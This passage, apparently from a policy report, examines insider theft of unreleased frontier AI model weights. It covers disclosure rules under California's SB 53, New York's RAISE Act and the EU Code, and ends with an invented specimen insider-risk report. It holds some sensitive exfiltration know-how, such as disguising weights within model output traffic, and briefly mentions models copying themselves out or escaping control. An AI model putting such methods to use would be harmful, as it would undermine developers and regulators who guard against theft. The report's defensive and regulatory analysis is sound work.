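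A model's value also affects how easy it is to steal, because a state will spend more on a target it wants more. A model that gives its owner a large lead may attract patient, expensive recruitment that a state would not attempt for a model already on sale. A company therefore cannot assume that its internal and public models face the same attackers and differ only in the number of sites that hold them.

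In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China is falling behind in the race to automate AI research, so it steals an unreleased model called Agent-2 from a fictional American company. The scenario illustrates why a state might steal an internal model, but it is not evidence that such a theft has happened or would be easy.

### Who would notice the theft

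Outsiders are less likely to notice the theft of an unreleased model. Many people know how a public model writes and what mistakes it makes, so they might recognise a stolen copy offered under another name. They could also send both models the same prompts and compare the answers. Only the developer and its testers can make that comparison for an internal model, and they would first need a reason to suspect a theft.

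If a government used the stolen model privately, outsiders would have even less evidence of the theft. They might see the government's hackers become more effective without knowing whether the cause was a stolen model, a better model of the government's own, or more staff. The public learned of the unapproved use of Mythos Preview because someone spoke to a journalist, and members of a foreign intelligence service are much less likely to do that.

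The developer itself may have a better chance of noticing the theft of an internal model, because the model sends out far less legitimate text than a public one and so gives a thief less traffic in which to hide the weights. If 1,000 employees each received 200 characters a second, the model would produce about 1.6 megabits a second. A thief who disguised the weights as an extra tenth of that traffic would need about 19 months to send one terabyte. At a public service generating 100,000 answers at once, the same method would take less than six days.

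A company benefits from this only if it keeps the internal model's answers separate from its other research traffic. Researchers routinely move datasets and checkpoints as large as the model. If those transfers share a network with the internal model, a stolen copy could look like ordinary work. The company would do better to give the weights their own network, with a low limit on outgoing data, from the first checkpoint worth stealing.

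## What developers must tell regulators about insider risk

California and New York require the largest AI developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from their own staff. The European Union asks the same of companies that sign its code of practice. None of the three caps the number of people who may copy the weights or specifically requires a company to report how many can.

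California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The table compares the two statutes with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code. The statutory texts come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and a New York State Assembly bill (2026).

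| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What they publish | A safety framework | A safety framework | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
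| What they file in confidence | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every quarter | The same | Full model reports |
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 15 days, but only if the theft causes death or injury | 72 hours, with the same condition | Five days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the Code itself |

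Smaller companies that train such models in the two states must still report incidents and publish basic information about each model.

### What the state laws cover

Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". New York's law uses the same words. This covers employees who plant a backdoor as well as those who steal weights. The clause does not mention insiders and outsiders working together, so a company could describe its defences against each without addressing collusion. The clause also does not cover algorithmic insights.

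Neither law defines "unreleased". The term could cover any weights that nobody outside the company can download, which would include those of most commercial models. But a company could read it as covering only the weights of models it has not yet launched, and stop describing its protections for a model's weights once the model launches.

New York's law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" these matters, while California's requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. New York therefore has a better basis for rejecting a vague answer, although Delaney and colleagues call the two laws substantially identical.

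The confidential summaries cover catastrophic risk from using a model inside the company. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. An employee using a helpful-only model to design a pathogen would fit this definition. An employee directing the model through a cyberattack might not, because a human would be supervising it. A foreign government using stolen weights to speed up its AI research probably wouldn't fit either. A company could therefore file a lawful summary that never mentions recruited insiders.

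### Thefts that nobody has to report

The injury condition leaves a large gap. If a foreign government copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report it in California or New York. Both laws require developers to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death within 24 hours, but only if the incidents already meet the legal definition. Read literally, this rule would not cover a theft by terrorists who had not yet hurt anyone.

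The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 listed theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them as incidents in their own right. The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 adopted California's narrower definition, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

The amendment also dropped the act's protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents, so it would cover a member of an insider-threat team who told the attorney general that the company was breaking its own framework. An ordinary engineer who refused a bribe would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

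### No minimum standard

Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard of protection. Each company has to follow its own framework. A company that promises two people will approve every copy of the weights breaks the law if it allows exceptions, but a prosecutor will struggle to prove a violation if the company promises only to restrict access "appropriately". A company could even state, as Anthropic does, that it does not defend against employees recruited by a national government, and still comply.

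The laws therefore give companies a reason to promise less, although the penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to these duties. The laws also make it harder to weaken a promise quietly, because a company must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will administer the act, can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask developers how many people can copy the weights.

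If developers file quarterly, California should have received several rounds of summaries by December 2026, but the law exempts them from public-records requests. New York has yet to receive its first. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that developers must register by 1 January and file each summary within 30 days of the quarter's end. The summary for the first quarter of 2027 would therefore be due by 30 April.

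### What the EU Code adds

The EU Code goes beyond the state laws by listing specific measures against insiders. Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, access to unreleased weights. It also calls for training staff to recognise and report insider threats, isolating models so they cannot copy themselves out, and checking training data for tampering. Other appendices add a register of every place the company stores weights, access reviews at least every six months, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. They also call for limits on how many people can reach the weights through software that isn't hardened against theft, but set no figure. A company can substitute another measure if it achieves the same purpose and the company justifies the change.

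Signatories must also name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The Code's definition of insider threats includes senior managers and industrial spies who get hired by the company. A company that excluded everyone with access to the weights from that list, as Anthropic's standard does, would have trouble meeting this requirement. The Code does not specify how much outside help an insider might have. It defines non-state hackers as roughly ten professionals with up to €1 million, close to RAND's OC3, and lets companies decide whether they also expect attacks by states.

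Developers must report stolen weights within five days, whether or not the theft causes injury. The Code defines exfiltration as access or transfer by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor". That term is an awkward fit for an engineer who is allowed to read the weights but not copy them. However, the Code's instruction to interpret its rules by their purpose suggests that theft by such an engineer should count.

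Companies must send their full reports to the EU's AI Office when they put a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they send an interim report first. The office may not learn how a company protected a model until the company has used it internally for months. If the company never puts the model on the market, it may not have to file a report.

### Means, motive and opportunity

None of these rules gives a template for reporting on insiders, so Delaney and colleagues propose one that fits all three. Under their template, the company makes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. In it, the company considers whether an insider would have the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

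Evidence on means shows how much an internal model adds to what an employee can already do. The company compares the internal model with public models in controlled trials and on tests of dangerous biological, chemical and cyber skills. It also reports how reliably the model refuses harmful requests from staff. If the internal model is no better than a public one, an insider gains little by misusing it, but that argument weakens as models improve.

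The guide puts tests of a model's ability to do AI research in its section on misbehaving models. A rival state might want the model's weights because of that ability, so a regulator judging how attractive the model is to a spy would need to read that section too.

On motive, the company describes how it vets people for high-risk roles and handles worrying behaviour. It lists security violations even when nobody has established bad intent, and reports how many people it flagged, as far as privacy law allows.

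Opportunity is easier to measure. The company reports how many people have each kind of access, what share of their activity it logs, and what controls it has on copying. It also reports the results of security tests, including tests in which the simulated insider has help from a foreign intelligence service.

Collusion can change willingness, skill and access at once. Suppose 2 per cent of a company's 500 employees would agree to steal the weights, 10 per cent have the skill and 10 per cent have the access. If these traits are independent, the company should expect to employ 0.1 people with all three. If a state supplies the skill, an employee needs only the other two, and the expected number rises to one. The state can also offer money to people with access, which raises the share who would agree. A company that assesses each factor separately could miss this combined effect.

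### A specimen report

The following entry uses invented figures for an invented company, Larkmoor AI. It mostly follows the guide's categories and adds a count of suspicious approaches.

**Confidential annex on insiders, January to March 2027.** L-5 is an unreleased model that has been in internal use since 18 January. We conclude that it does not materially increase the risk from insiders.

| Indicator | Last quarter | This quarter |
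|---|---|---|
| **Means** | | |
| Cyberattack exercises completed with the best public model | 31% | 31% |
| Exercises completed with Larkmoor's best internal model | 33% | 58% |
| **Motive** | | |
| Fully vetted people among those who can copy the weights | 38 of 38 | 88 of 120 |
| Security violations recorded | 14 | 3 |
| **Opportunity** | | |
| People who can send prompts to the model | 2,400 | 2,900 |
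| People with access to a helpful-only version | 25 | 140 |
| Staff prompts logged | 99% | 91% |
| Copies of the weights approved by two people | 40 of 40 | 171 of 180 |
| Tests in which a state-backed "insider" stole the weights undetected | 1 of 4 | No tests |
| Suspicious approaches reported by staff | 1 | 6 |

A regulator should worry most about the 32 people who can copy the weights but have not passed full vetting. One of them could be a planted hire whom vetting might have caught. In total, 120 people can copy the weights, six times RAND's SL3 limit of 20. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a recruit, increasing the group from 38 people to 120 raises the chance that it includes at least one recruit from about 4 to 11 per cent.

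Nine copies were made without a second approval, and a single copy is enough for a theft. The regulator would want to know who made them and where they are now. If Larkmoor's framework promises two approvals and a court counts each copy as a separate violation, the company could face penalties of up to $9 million in California and $25 million in New York.

Security violations fell, but Larkmoor also logged less of what its staff did, so the fall may not mean that staff broke fewer rules. If staff sent two million prompts, 180,000 went unlogged. The danger is greatest if those prompts went to the helpful-only version of the model, because an employee could use it to answer a criminal group's questions without leaving a record.

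Larkmoor also stopped simulating a state-backed insider after one of the four tests ended in an undetected theft. Four tests are too few to measure the risk precisely. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate of undetected theft could be from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. The company needed more tests, especially once it had a model worth stealing.

L-5's lead over the best public model grew from two percentage points to 27, which undermines Larkmoor's conclusion that the risk has not increased. Under the guide, a change this large calls for a new safety case within 14 days, even if the quarterly report is not yet due.

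The six reported approaches may mean that staff trust the reporting channel, so they are less alarming than they look. They could also be part of a wider recruitment campaign. If several developers reported similar approaches, a regulator could spot the campaign before any one company did.

### Who should see the figures

A recruiter who read Larkmoor's entry would learn that the company has many unvetted people with access and gaps in its logs. Delaney and colleagues therefore want evidence about insiders to go in a confidential annex, separate from the material on misbehaving models. They compare the annex to reports of simulated break-ins, which companies rarely publish.

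The disadvantage of a confidential annex is that outsiders cannot check the company's conclusion. SB 53 requires a developer to describe and justify redactions in the documents it publishes, but the annex is not published, so the public might not even know what subjects it covers.

Confidential reports also collect information about several companies' weaknesses in one government office, where a foreign government could try to recruit an official. California and New York both require precautions to restrict access. New York expressly allows DIGIT to share the summaries with other government bodies, which would help if a summary contained signs of foreign recruitment. California's rule on sharing mentions incident and whistleblower reports but not these summaries, so its officials' authority to alert the FBI is less clear.

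The annex is useful only if the regulator has people who can assess it. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois will require independent safety audits from the start of 2027. If those audits cover insider controls, an auditor could publish a judgement on the controls without revealing the details behind it.

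Some information could be public without helping a thief much. A company could disclose which kinds of insider its security standard excludes and whether independent testers had simulated an insider with a state's support. Figures on vetting and access are more sensitive. A company that published them only when they looked good would reveal a problem as soon as it stopped. Publishing them a year late, on a fixed schedule, would give the company time to fix any weakness before the figures became public.
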